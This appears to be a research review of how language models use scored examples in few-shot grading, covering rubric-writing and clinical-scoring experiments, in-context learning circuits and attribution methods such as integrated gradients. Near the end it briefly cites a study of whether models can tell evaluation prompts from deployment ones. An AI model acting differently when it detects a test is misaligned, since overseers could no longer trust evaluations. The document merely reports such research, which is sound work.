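In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts of this kind in science marking. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with 47 billion parameters, and 12 questions for middle-school pupils, mostly on physics. Each question had an analytic rubric, a list of separate rules that a good answer should satisfy. For each question, they gave Mixtral the human rubrics for the other 11 and had it write its own. One version of the prompt also included up to five graded answers to that question.

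A second language model compared the meaning of Mixtral's rules with that of the human ones, and the researchers summarised the match as an F1 score. Mixtral then used each rubric to score 100 pupils' answers per question.

| Rubric used for scoring | Match with human rubric (F1) | Scoring accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.8% |
| Human | 1.000 | 50.4% |
| Mixtral's | 0.664 | 49.4% |
| Mixtral's, written with graded answers in view | 0.350 | 48.4% |
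| Mixtral's, written with a general description of each level in view | 0.752 | 54.6% |

Seeing graded answers cut the match with the human rubric almost in half, a statistically significant drop, but accuracy fell by only one percentage point, or 12 answers in 1,200. Wu and colleagues stress that rubrics closer to the human one gave more accurate scores, with a rank correlation of 0.94. They calculated that correlation from the averages of six set-ups, one of which had no rubric. Three of the other five differ in accuracy by no more than a percentage point.

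The rules show how the match could fall so far while accuracy hardly changed. One question was about how heating changes the movement of water molecules and the temperature of the water. Given graded answers, Mixtral wrote rules such as "The model shows the kinetic energy of the water molecules before and after heating", where "the model" is the pupil's explanation. A pupil could satisfy this rule without saying whether the energy rises or falls. But pupils who mention kinetic energy have probably understood the process, so checking for the keyword often gives the right score. The check would stop working if pupils learned to include the keyword without the explanation.

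A model-written rubric is only indirect evidence of how a model scores, because Mixtral might not follow the rules it writes. More importantly, the graded answers appeared only in the prompt for writing the rubric, so the experiment doesn't measure how examples in the scoring prompt change scores. A more direct test would have Mixtral score answers that contain the right keywords but faulty reasoning, with and without graded examples in the prompt.

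The F1 figures also depend on wording. When Mixtral described what happens to cold air in a ball and the human rule described hot air, the comparison counted a miss, although the science is the same. Mixtral was also a weak scorer. The test answers were balanced across levels, so guessing would get about 33% right on three-level questions and 50% on two-level ones. A stronger model might rely less on keywords.

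### Wrong scores on clinical transcripts

*Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a corrupted-label control on a real scoring task. The ADOS-2 is a standard observation for assessing autism, in which a trained examiner leads a child through set activities and codes the child's behaviour. The researchers used automatic transcripts of sessions with 48 children, all in Chinese and most about an hour long. They chose eight items that mainly concern speech, such as conversation and rapport. Clinicians had scored each item 0, 1 or 2, with higher scores for greater difficulties. They used eight children's transcripts to check output formats and tested the models on the other 40. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and methods before scoring began.

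The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode on. It first condensed each transcript into a summary with up to eight pieces of evidence per item. The few-shot prompt then included the evidence for three other children, one at each score, before the model scored the target child. For the control, the researchers kept the same three children but changed scores of 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0. They later repeated the test without reasoning, using both Qwen and a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

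| | Qwen, reasoning | Qwen, no reasoning | DeepSeek, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK without examples | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| QWK with correct scores | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| QWK with wrong scores | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Scores changed by the wrong examples | 34% | 14% | 10% |
| Share of those that moved as the examples' scores did | 61% | 67% | 48% |

Models did not do significantly better with correct example scores than with wrong ones in any of the three set-ups. A model that had learned the clinicians' standard from the examples would have done much better with the correct scores. Suppose the clinicians gave each score equally often and a model shown correctly scored examples matched their scores perfectly, for a QWK of 1. If it followed the altered examples just as closely, it would give a 1 for every 0, a 2 for every 1 and a 0 for every 2, and its QWK would fall to −0.5.

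Yet the examples' scores did affect Qwen's predictions. With reasoning on, 107 of its 318 usable predictions changed when the examples had wrong scores. Each changed prediction could go to either of two other scores, so half should match the alteration by chance, and 61% did. Lin and colleagues did not measure how often Qwen's scores change across repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of the 107 changes may be random. Without reasoning, where this problem does not arise, 67% of the changes matched.

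Even so, the matching changes do not prove that Qwen learned which evidence goes with which score. The alteration also changed the last example's score, so a model that leaned towards that score would move in the same direction. Swapping the scores of the first two examples and leaving the last alone would help separate these explanations. DeepSeek's changes matched the alteration no more often than expected by chance.

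The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit from correct scores. For Qwen with reasoning, the estimated advantage was 0.01, with a lower 95% bound of −0.08. If the uncertainty is about the same in both directions, an advantage of up to about 0.10 remains possible. Each child also had only one set of clinician scores, so nobody knows how well two clinicians would have agreed on these sessions. The prompts had only one example per score, and using different children, or more of them, might have worked better. Hour-long transcripts without speaker labels are also much harder to score than a pupil's paragraph.

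### Reacting to scores without adopting the standard

Lin and colleagues distinguish between sensitivity and benefit. A model is sensitive to the examples' scores if changing them changes the scores it gives, and it benefits from them if correct example scores bring its scores closer to the human ones. When Qwen's examples had wrong scores, 45 of its predictions became correct, 38 became incorrect, and 24 changed from one wrong score to another. Counting only the changes would show that Qwen was sensitive to the examples' scores, but not whether it was learning the clinicians' scale from them.

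One reason for the lack of benefit may be that Qwen was poor at comparing children. An example's score is useful only if the model can tell how the target compares with the example. In a separate test, Qwen judged whether the target child showed fewer, similar or greater difficulties than each of the three other children, without seeing their scores. It was right 46% of the time. Comparing Qwen's rubric-based score for the target with the clinician's score for the other child gave the right answer 53% of the time.

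The clinicians' scores were more useful for calibrating the model's output than as examples in the prompt. When Qwen scored the full transcripts without examples, it put too many children in the middle of the scale, such as giving 37 of the 40 a 1 for social response. But its expected scores ranked the children better than its printed scores did. Lin and colleagues used the clinicians' scores for the other 47 children to choose cut-points on the expected score, and QWK rose from 0.30 to 0.50. Batch calibration, which uses no clinician scores, reached 0.46. These follow-up results come from the same 40 children, and the cut-points did not significantly improve DeepSeek's results. For Qwen, at least, much of the disagreement with clinicians seems to have come from where it drew the boundaries between scores, and three examples per item did not correct that.

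Examples may be better at showing the range of a scale than the boundaries between its grades. In Kubesch and colleagues' few-shot set-up, example exams chosen for their similarity to the target often pulled the model's grades towards that of the latest very good or very bad example. A fixed set of one excellent, one average and one failed exam avoided this. Such a set shows the model both ends and the middle of the scale, but not what separates a 2 from a 3.

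The method in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026), GUIDE, targets the boundaries between grades by looking for examples that are similar in meaning but have different grades. For the puddle question, a suitable pair would be "The water turns to vapour", with a 2, and "The sun's heat turns the water to vapour", with a 3. The second adds only the cause, which the rubric requires for the higher score. On datasets from physics, chemistry and teacher education, GUIDE significantly reduced errors between neighbouring grades.

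This is some evidence that well-chosen examples can convey part of a standard. But GUIDE changes both the texts the model sees and the grades that go with them, so the improvement alone does not show that the grades caused it. Swapping the two grades in each pair would test this, because the improvement should disappear if it depends on the grades.

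## What happens inside the model between the examples and the score?

When small language models use examples to label short sentences, they seem to use a lookup. The model stores what kind of sentence each label followed, finds the stored entries that match the target, and copies their label. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced these steps in three models. They did not test essays, rubrics or graded scales, so it is only a hypothesis that a model scoring a student's answer uses its examples in the same way. Earlier accounts describe learning from examples as copying, recognising a familiar task or a kind of regression, and the lookup has something in common with each.

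### Attention heads, the residual stream and patching

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B, one of the three models), and each layer adds something to it. This running total is the token's residual stream. Some of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A head computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for every token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value vector the head adds to the current token's residual stream. The rest of what a layer adds comes from MLPs, small networks that process each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

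Activation patching tests what each part of a model contributes to its output. A researcher runs two prompts that differ in one respect, copies part of the internal state from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second output shifts toward the first. If copying one attention head's output changes the answer, that head carried information the answer depends on. A researcher can also knock out a head by replacing its output with the head's average output over many prompts. Both tests need a comparison with randomly chosen heads, because disturbing any part of a network can change its output.

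### A lookup inside the prompt

Gao and Gao's prompts look like this invented one:

> The soup was cold -> bar
>
> We loved the garden -> foo
>
> The bus broke down -> bar
>
> A perfect day out -> foo
>
> The room smelled of smoke ->

The examples label complaints "bar" and praise "foo", so the target, a complaint, should get "bar". Neither word has a relevant meaning, so the model can learn the link only from the examples. Gao and Gao measured effects on the margin of "bar" over "foo". They mainly studied the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have had no training to follow instructions. Figures are for Qwen3-4B unless another model is named.

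By the time the upper layers do the lookup, the residual stream at each label token holds both the label ("bar") and the class of the sentence before it (a complaint). The class serves as the key and the label as the value. Gao and Gao tested the two separately by changing the prompt. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout lowered the margin by 7.18 nats, and patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of that change. They then kept the labels but replaced the sentence in one example with a sentence of the other class, so that "bar" might follow "We had a lovely lunch". With six examples, this lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. In the eight heads with the sharpest attention, the new sentence lowered the margin through the keys (−0.55 nats) but not through the values (+0.10). Replacing the original sentence with another of the same class and length moved the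 margin by only 0.08 nats.

Replacing the sentence lowered Llama's margin by just 0.23 nats, though the margin with six examples was only about 0.40 to begin with.

Attention heads have to carry the class from the sentence to its label. Gao and Gao attribute this to about twenty writer heads in the middle layers. The evidence for particular writer heads is weak, since knocking out six of them had no more effect than knocking out six random heads from the same layers.

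At the final arrow, the model also needs the target's class, and two heads supply much of that information. Patching in their outputs from a run with a target of the other class lowered the margin by 0.53 nats, or 40% of the effect of changing the target itself. Patching random pairs of heads changed the margin by less than 0.05. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers then compare the target's class with the stored ones. In the prompt above, they would attend more to the first and third labels than to the other two, and copy "bar".

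A head's attention weights always add up to one, so any attention that does not go to the labels has to go somewhere else. In the readers, much of it goes to the first token of the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. Gao and Gao give a formula for the share of a reader's attention that lands on matching labels:

m = n·eᴸ / (n·eᴸ + (N − n) + r + eˢ)

N is the number of examples, and n is the number whose class matches the target. L measures how much more strongly the head attends to a matching label than to one that doesn't match, s measures the same for the sink, and r covers the other tokens. In the prompt above, N is 4 and n is 2. If L were 2, r were 1 and s were 4.6, only 0.13 of the head's attention would go to the two "bar" tokens, and most of the rest would go to the sink.

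Constants fitted on prompts with twelve examples predicted the readers' attention when each class had one example, with a median error of 0.07. The same constants failed on prompts with eighteen examples, overestimating the attention to matching labels in more than 90% of heads. One reader gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine. Gao and Gao don't know why the total stayed almost fixed as examples were added.

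### The repeat signal and the brakes

The lookup depends on whether any label has occurred twice. The model picked the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels, and later heads combine their outputs into a single direction in the residual stream at the final arrow. When Gao and Gao added this direction to prompts without repeats, the sink's advantage over matching labels fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three readers. Random directions of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats. In the calculation above, lowering s by 3 would raise the share for matching labels from 0.13 to 0.65.

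The effect on the answer is less clear. The added signal raised the margin by 0.25 nats at its natural strength, with an interval that included zero, and by 0.78 nats at double strength. Removing the signal from prompts with repeats lowered the margin by 0.72 nats. In SmolLM3, knocking out the repeat detectors raised the margin by 0.90 nats instead of lowering it. Gao and Gao claim that the detectors affect behaviour only in Qwen.

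They also suggest that the signal exists because most text contains no examples to look up, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. To test this, they trained tiny models with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. The signal appeared only when the training data made lookup useless on prompts without repeated labels.

The readers favour recent labels, and a group of 24 brake heads counteracts this by lowering the probability of the last label. In the example prompt, they would lower the probability of "foo", which helps. When the brake heads are disabled, the model favours whichever label came last. Weak brake heads could therefore be one cause of the recency bias that Yoshida measured in GPT-3.5's essay ratings, but outside researchers cannot inspect that model's internals to check.

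This table gives the change in the margin, in nats, when Gao and Gao knocked out heads on new prompts with twelve examples:

| Heads knocked out | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

With six examples, Llama's readers had no detectable effect. The brakes seem to do more than correct for order. If the last label is the right answer about half the time, heads that opposed only that label would help as often as they hurt, and removing them would barely change the average margin. The large gains from removing the brakes suggest that they also oppose the label the readers are copying, as similar heads do in other circuits.

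No single reader is essential. Knocking out the most important one removed 0.09 nats, and no head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so at least seven heads must contribute to a margin of 1.3 nats. As a group, though, the readers carry much of the information. Gao and Gao patched in the outputs of twenty readers from a paired prompt in which one sentence had the other class. In Qwen, this reproduced 1.08 nats of the 1.80-nat difference between the two prompts. It reproduced the whole difference in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama.

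They then replaced the output of every head except the ones they had identified at the final arrow. An early set of 79 heads kept roughly half of the margin or a little more. A later set of 189, about a sixth of the heads in Qwen, gave a larger margin than the whole model, because many of the heads left out normally reduce it. The identified heads are therefore enough to produce the right label from the stored classes, but they don't reproduce the model's confidence in it.

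### Could the same lookup produce a score?

Gao and Gao limit their account to two-class sentence labeling and a related task they call function selection, with short sentences, one-token labels and up to twelve examples. Most of the evidence comes from base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They found the same kinds of parts in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the heads that did the lookup in the base Qwen3-4B also did it in the version trained to follow instructions. They did not study long texts, instructions or tasks with many classes.

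Scores also differ from "foo" and "bar" in having a meaning before the model sees any examples. Gao and Gao measured the effect of a label's meaning by using labels such as "animal" and "food", first correctly and then swapped. The margin was 5.40 nats with the correct labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum, 2.87, is the part that depends on the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, is the part that depends on what the words mean. The second part comes mostly from outside the lookup. Both parts were about two and a half times as large in the instruction-trained version. A model that has learned what a good answer looks like, and has a rubric in the prompt, could produce much of its score without using the examples.

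If scoring does use the lookup, examples could help a model apply a distinction it already makes between responses but not learn a new one. Some classes never worked as keys, such as whether a word had an odd or even number of letters, because the model did not represent them in a usable form. When Gao and Gao wrote the class into the labels and the target by hand, accuracy on one such task rose from 50% to 71%. This limit would fit the autism study by Lin and colleagues, in which Qwen compared children poorly and gained little from correctly scored examples.

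Lin and colleagues used one child as the example for each score, so no score was repeated among the examples. Under Gao and Gao's account, the repeat signal from such a prompt might barely activate the lookup. But a rubric also names the scores, and the repeat detectors may respond to those mentions too. An investigator could test this by comparing prompts that have one example per score with prompts that have two, with and without numbers in the rubric, while measuring the readers' attention.

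The simplest test of the whole hypothesis would use a yes-or-no rubric category and an open model. The investigator would replace one example's response with one that deserves the other mark, leave the printed mark unchanged, and patch the keys at that mark. If the model uses the lookup, the patched keys should account for much of the change in the margin, while a different response that deserves the same mark should change little. On a graded scale, knocking out the readers should shrink the part of the score shift that depends on which score goes with which response, and knocking out random heads should not.

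Experiments with two classes cannot show how a model represents a scale of 1 to 5. The model might store quality as a position on the scale, in which case an example worth a 4 should affect a target worth a 3 more than an example worth a 1 does. If it instead stores five unrelated classes, nearness would make no difference. Essays are harder still, because the heads would have to condense a judgement of several hundred words into the residual stream of a single token. In a model that reasons before it scores, the examples can also affect the score through every token of the reasoning, so the investigator would have to patch far more than the last position.

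### Copying, recognising and fitting

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models learn from examples through induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. At the final arrow of the example prompt, a plain induction head would find the four earlier arrows and copy both "bar" and "foo", with no way to choose between them. Gao and Gao describe their readers as induction heads that match a class instead of a token, which would let them choose. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) question whether induction heads matter much for few-shot tasks. They knocked out induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, sparing any that also ranked high as function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as knocking out random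 heads. Earlier work had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

Function vectors are compact summaries of a task. In 2023, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues independently found that adding the outputs of certain attention heads to a run without examples can make the model perform the task. To identify these heads, researchers shuffle the labels in the examples, restore one head's average output from correct prompts, and measure how far the right answer recovers. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling these heads seriously reduces few-shot accuracy, especially in larger models. Some of the heads began as induction heads earlier in training, but none changed in the other direction. Function vectors don't explain how the model computes them from the examples. Averaging over prompts also suits fixed tasks, such as giving the opposite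 of a word, but if half the prompts label complaints "bar" and half label them "foo", the average loses the link between complaints and their label that the model needs.

On another view, examples help the model identify a task that it already knows. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that a model learns in training to infer the hidden topic or style of a document, and treats a list of examples in the same way. The prediction is then an average over possible tasks c, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt:

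p(y | prompt) = Σ꜀ p(y | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt)

If the model starts with even odds between "bar means a complaint" and "bar means praise", and each example is three times as likely if bar means a complaint, then after four examples the odds are 3⁴, or 81 to 1, in favor of "complaint". Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text and reproduced several familiar effects, including sensitivity to the order of examples and cases where examples hurt performance.

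*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) presents evidence against the latent-task account. Liu gave four models eight examples that described animals but were labelled, in no consistent pattern, with nonsense words such as "vex" and "orb". The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the sensible answer. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from inconsistent nonsense labels and should fall back on what it already knows. But that depends on which tasks the learner considers. If one of them is "continue with words from this list", the nonsense labels are good evidence for it. The latent-task account can fit almost any result in this way unless researchers specify the possible tasks beforehand, which is hard to do for a model trained on much of the internet.

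The last of these accounts treats learning from examples as fitting a small model inside the large one. As Gao and Gao summarise it, von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for linear regression, attention can carry out something equivalent to gradient descent, the method that adjusts parameters step by step to reduce error. The algebra for one step is short. Suppose the examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the fitted weights w start at zero. One step of size η on the squared error gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a target x is

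w·x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

This is a sum of the examples' labels, each weighted by how closely that example's text matches the target. An attention head without the usual normalisation could compute it directly, with xᵢ as the key, yᵢ as the value and x as the query.

These results come from artificial regression tasks, and Gao and Gao found no step that resembled a gradient update in their models. However, a single gradient step from zero has much the same form as a lookup, so the regression and lookup accounts differ only if the model takes further steps to check its fit against the examples and correct the remaining errors. Some methods for crediting a score to particular examples build on the regression account, so how far to trust those methods depends partly on which account is right.

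### Recognising the labels and learning the link

A model has to recognise from the example prompt that the answer is "foo" or "bar", and learn which of them goes with complaints. Pan and colleagues (2023) call the first task recognition and the second task learning. The corrupted-label control from the previous section separates roughly the same two things.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible for task recognition and for task learning. Each token has an output vector that determines how the model's final residual stream translates into that token's probability. The output vectors of the labels span a small space. A head scores high on task recognition if a large part of its output lies in that space, which raises the labels' probabilities above those of all other words. It scores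 high on task learning if that part of its output points towards the right label and away from the wrong ones.

In Llama-3-8B and other models, the heads that ranked high for task recognition were largely different from those that ranked high for task learning. The top tenth of induction heads fell, on average, in about the top fifth of the task-recognition ranking, but about halfway down the task-learning ranking, as random heads would. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mainly help the model recognise the possible labels. This agrees with what a plain induction head would do at the final arrow of the example prompt.

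Recognition can also override a correct answer. In another of Liu's experiments, all eight examples had the label "cat", and the models then had to label descriptions of dogs. Six base models got between 0% and 12% right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and none right when all eight were.

Liu used patching to show where this happened in Pythia-1B, a small open model with 16 layers. Replacing the attention outputs in three layers with those from a correctly labelled prompt raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the 0.443 that the correct labels gave. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured "dog" over "cat" even when every label was "cat", and the upper layers reversed this.

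The puddle prompt from the first section has the same gap, since neither of its examples scored a 2. A modern scorer would probably do much better than Liu's results suggest, because Liu's prompts had no rubric where the missing label could appear, and a standard chat format reduced the effect to 18 points in one instruction-trained Llama model. Including an example at every score is still an easy precaution.

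Examples can also change how a model uses information it already has. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave models a long list of fruits that traced a random path over a hidden grid. The models then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Worked examples from other grids improved accuracy, but a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, could recover the grid's layout equally well with and without them. The examples had moved this information to a different part of the internal vectors, and removing it there harmed predictions more than it did without examples.

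Grid tracking differs greatly from grading, but it suggests one way scored examples might help. If a model already distinguishes strong answers from weak ones, examples might make its score depend more on that distinction. To test this, an investigator could train a probe to predict human scores from the model's internal vectors and see whether examples improve the probe's predictions or only the printed score.

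### When one example contradicts the others

A set of scored examples may contain a mistake, or two similar answers that raters scored differently. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied a simpler kind of conflict in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. In one task, a question mark stands for an unknown operation, which the model must work out from examples such as 4 ? 3 = 7, 6 ? 1 = 7 and 8 ? 3 = 11. The researchers then made one example follow a different rule, such as 5 ? 2 = 10. A second task used invented words for colours. They tested two Qwen3 and two Llama models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all of which did poorly on both tasks without examples.

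A single contradictory example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and by as much as 58 in one case. Accuracy fell even with seven correct examples and only one wrong one. In the arithmetic task, when the conflict turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the contradictory example 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. There were only three possible operations, so a model that chose a wrong one at random would have matched the contradictory example half the time.

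Jiao and colleagues describe two phases inside the network. Linear probes detected both the correct rule and the wrong one in the early and middle layers. The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at each layer, to see what the model would have answered at that point. Neither rule had much probability until the late layers, where both rose together. In one late layer, one contradictory example lowered the correct rule's probability from 0.62 to 0.52 and raised the wrong rule's from 0 to 0.30.

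The evidence for the first phase is weaker than it looks. Jiao and colleagues trained each probe to say whether a rule occurred anywhere in the examples, even if only one example followed it. A probe that responds to one contradictory example therefore doesn't show that the model treats the rule as a candidate answer. Jiao and colleagues also measured accuracy with step-by-step reasoning but asked for the operation directly when they looked inside the model, so the internal results may not describe how the errors arose.

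To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers scored each head in two ways. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to certain positions in the list and change their output sharply when the example there is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, are those whose support for the correct rule falls most when a contradictory example appears. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared ten of their top twenty susceptible heads and four of their top twenty vulnerability heads.

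Switching off five to ten of these heads usually improved accuracy under conflict, while switching off random heads lowered it. The largest relative gain was 11.1%, in Llama-3.2-3B, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. But gains passed 10% in only two of the four models, and in Qwen3-4B they never reached 2%. Results also depended on the number of heads switched off. Llama-3.2-3B had its best gain with eight heads, but no gain with five chosen by the same ranking. The published tests cover only prompts with a conflict, so switching off the heads might also make the model worse at using examples that agree. For someone writing a scoring prompt, checking the examples for contradictions is easier and removes the cause.

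## How can a change in score be traced to particular words?

Knocking out attention heads can show which parts of a model use its examples, but someone reviewing a score is more likely to ask which words affected it. Attribution methods give each word or token in the prompt a number for how much it contributed to the output. A saliency map displays these numbers, usually as shading over the text, and can cover the rubric and examples as well as the target response.

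Casabianca and colleagues suggest that saliency maps could help show how in-context examples influence scores, and that subject experts could check the maps for bias. They also note that such tools are still rare in educational assessment and that the explanations need evaluation. Researchers have improved the methods since then, but nobody seems to have published a map of how scored examples affect the scores a prompted model gives to essays or short answers.

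### Removing words

The simplest method is to remove a word and score the response again. Suppose a model scores the answer "Sun and heat turn the water to vapour" under the puddle rubric, and an investigator tries it with and without two of the words:

| Words kept | Expected score |
|---|---|
| "Sun" and "heat" | 2.8 |
| "heat" only | 2.7 |
| "Sun" only | 2.6 |
| Neither | 2.0 |

Removing only "Sun" lowers the score by 0.1, and removing only "heat" lowers it by 0.2. Removing both lowers it by 0.8, because either word is nearly enough to convey the cause. Removing one word at a time, called occlusion, therefore underestimates the effect of words that can substitute for each other.

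LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes several words at once. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the words that remain. Copies closer to the original usually count for more. A word's attribution is its coefficient in the linear model. With the four versions above and equal weights, the fit is

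expected score = 2.125 + 0.35 × ("Sun" kept) + 0.45 × ("heat" kept)

The two attributions now add up to the full 0.8. Each prediction is still off by 0.125, because a linear model can't represent how one word makes the other less necessary.

Both methods work without access to the model's weights, so they can be used on commercial models. It helps to have the probability of each score, because if the model printed only its most likely score, the first three rows would probably all show a 3. Removing words leaves broken sentences, so a model may lower the score because of bad grammar rather than missing content.

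### Gradients

An investigator with access to the model's weights can measure a word's effect without removing the word. The gradient shows how fast the output would change if a token's embedding, its vector before the first layer, changed slightly. It has as many entries as the embedding, so researchers reduce it to one number per token. They either take its length or use Input × Gradient, which multiplies each gradient entry by the matching embedding entry and adds up the products.

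For an expected score, the gradient is

∂S/∂eᵢ = Σₖ p(k) · (k − S) · ∂zₖ/∂eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and zₖ is the logit of score k, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. In the first section's puddle table, the probabilities without examples were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the expected score S was 2.1, so the logits of scores 1, 2 and 3 have weights of −0.22, −0.05 and +0.27. A word increases the expected score mainly by raising the logit of 3 or lowering the logit of 1.

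If the model were almost certain of a 2, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.998 and 0.001, the weights would shrink to −0.001, 0 and +0.001. Every word would seem unimportant, including the words that had made the model certain. This problem is called saturation. Using the margin between two scores avoids it at the final step, because the margin is the difference between their logits, but saturation can also occur inside the network.

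Plain gradients are also noisy and can differ sharply between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging gradients over many copies of the input, each with a little random variation added.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. Instead of measuring the gradient only at the actual input, the method adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a blank input:

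IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the output to explain, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its embedding's entries. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the path, often 20 to 50 of them.

A simplified version of the sun-and-heat case shows why the path matters. Let a and b be the strengths of the two words, from 0 (blank) to 1 (fully present), and let the score be 2 + min(a + b, 1), so that either word alone is enough for a 3. When both words are fully present, each has a gradient of zero, and removing either one leaves the score at 3. But when both words increase together from blank, the score rises from 2 to 3 over the first half of the path and then stays flat. Each word has a gradient of 1 over that first half and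 0 over the second, so each gets an attribution of 0.5.

The attributions add up to 1, which is the score with both words minus the score with neither. Attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), apart from approximation error, a property called completeness. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) explains that the method also gives identical maps for any two models that produce the same output for every input. Such a map therefore cannot show which internal mechanism produced a score.

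The choice of baseline matters because, by completeness, the attributions add up to the difference between the essay's score and the baseline's score. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020), an early application to essay scoring, used all-zero embeddings as the baseline on the grounds that an empty essay should score 0. It describes the word attributions as adding up to the essay's score, which is true only if the model gives the blank input a 0. This can't happen when the score is an expected value on a scale of 1 to 3, because the lowest possible score is 1.

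To study the examples, an investigator could use a baseline that blanks only the examples and leaves the rubric and target response unchanged. Because x − x′ is zero for every unchanged token, all the attribution would go to the examples. It would add up to the expected score with the examples minus the expected score with blanks in their place. This differs slightly from the score shift because the blanks still take up space in the prompt. If the baseline were instead the same prompt with wrong scores on its examples, all the attribution would go to the score tokens and add up to the part of the shift that depends on correct scores.

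Neither a zero embedding nor most points along the path correspond to real text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that results depend on the baseline and the number of steps. It describes a discretised version whose path stays closer to real words but requires more computation.

| Method | Access needed | Runs for one map |
|---|---|---|
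| Removing one word at a time | Scores | One per word, plus the original |
| LIME | Scores | Often hundreds or more |
| Plain gradient | Weights | One forward and one backward |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Often 20 to 50 of each |

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (September 2026) had two Phi-3 models classify 300 prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and used integrated gradients to attribute the difference between the two logits to the words of each prompt. The same method would suit a yes-or-no rubric. The study left out the attributions of the surrounding instructions, but a study of scoring would have to keep them, because those instructions would include the rubric and the examples.

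### Comparing two maps

One map on its own is hard to interpret, because some tokens get high attributions in almost any prompt. Comparing the maps of two prompts that differ in one respect removes much of this background. For a scored response, the most useful comparison is probably between the same response with and without examples. Take the answer "It evaporates because the road is dry", which has the right process and the wrong cause. The numbers are invented, and the baseline blanks only the answer:

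| Part of the answer | Attribution without examples | Attribution with examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "evaporates" | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| "because the road is dry" | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| "It" | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

If the blank answer scores 1.1 in both prompts, the expected score is 1.4 without examples and 2.0 with them, so the score shift is 0.6. The increase in the attribution of "evaporates" accounts for 0.4 of the shift, and the smaller penalty for the wrong cause accounts for the other 0.2. This would be some evidence that the examples had encouraged the model to reward a keyword. If the examples also changed the score of the blank answer, that part of the shift would not be due to any word in the response.

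Where possible, investigators should compare attributions that have not been rescaled. Some software rescales every attribution map to the same total, so one word's share can fall just because another's has risen.

### The 2023 study of flipped labels

In *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps*, Fuxiao Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared saliency maps of prompts for classifying film reviews. They believed this was the first attempt to study in-context learning in this way. They wrote the paper for a University of Maryland course on explainable language processing, and Casabianca and colleagues cite it.

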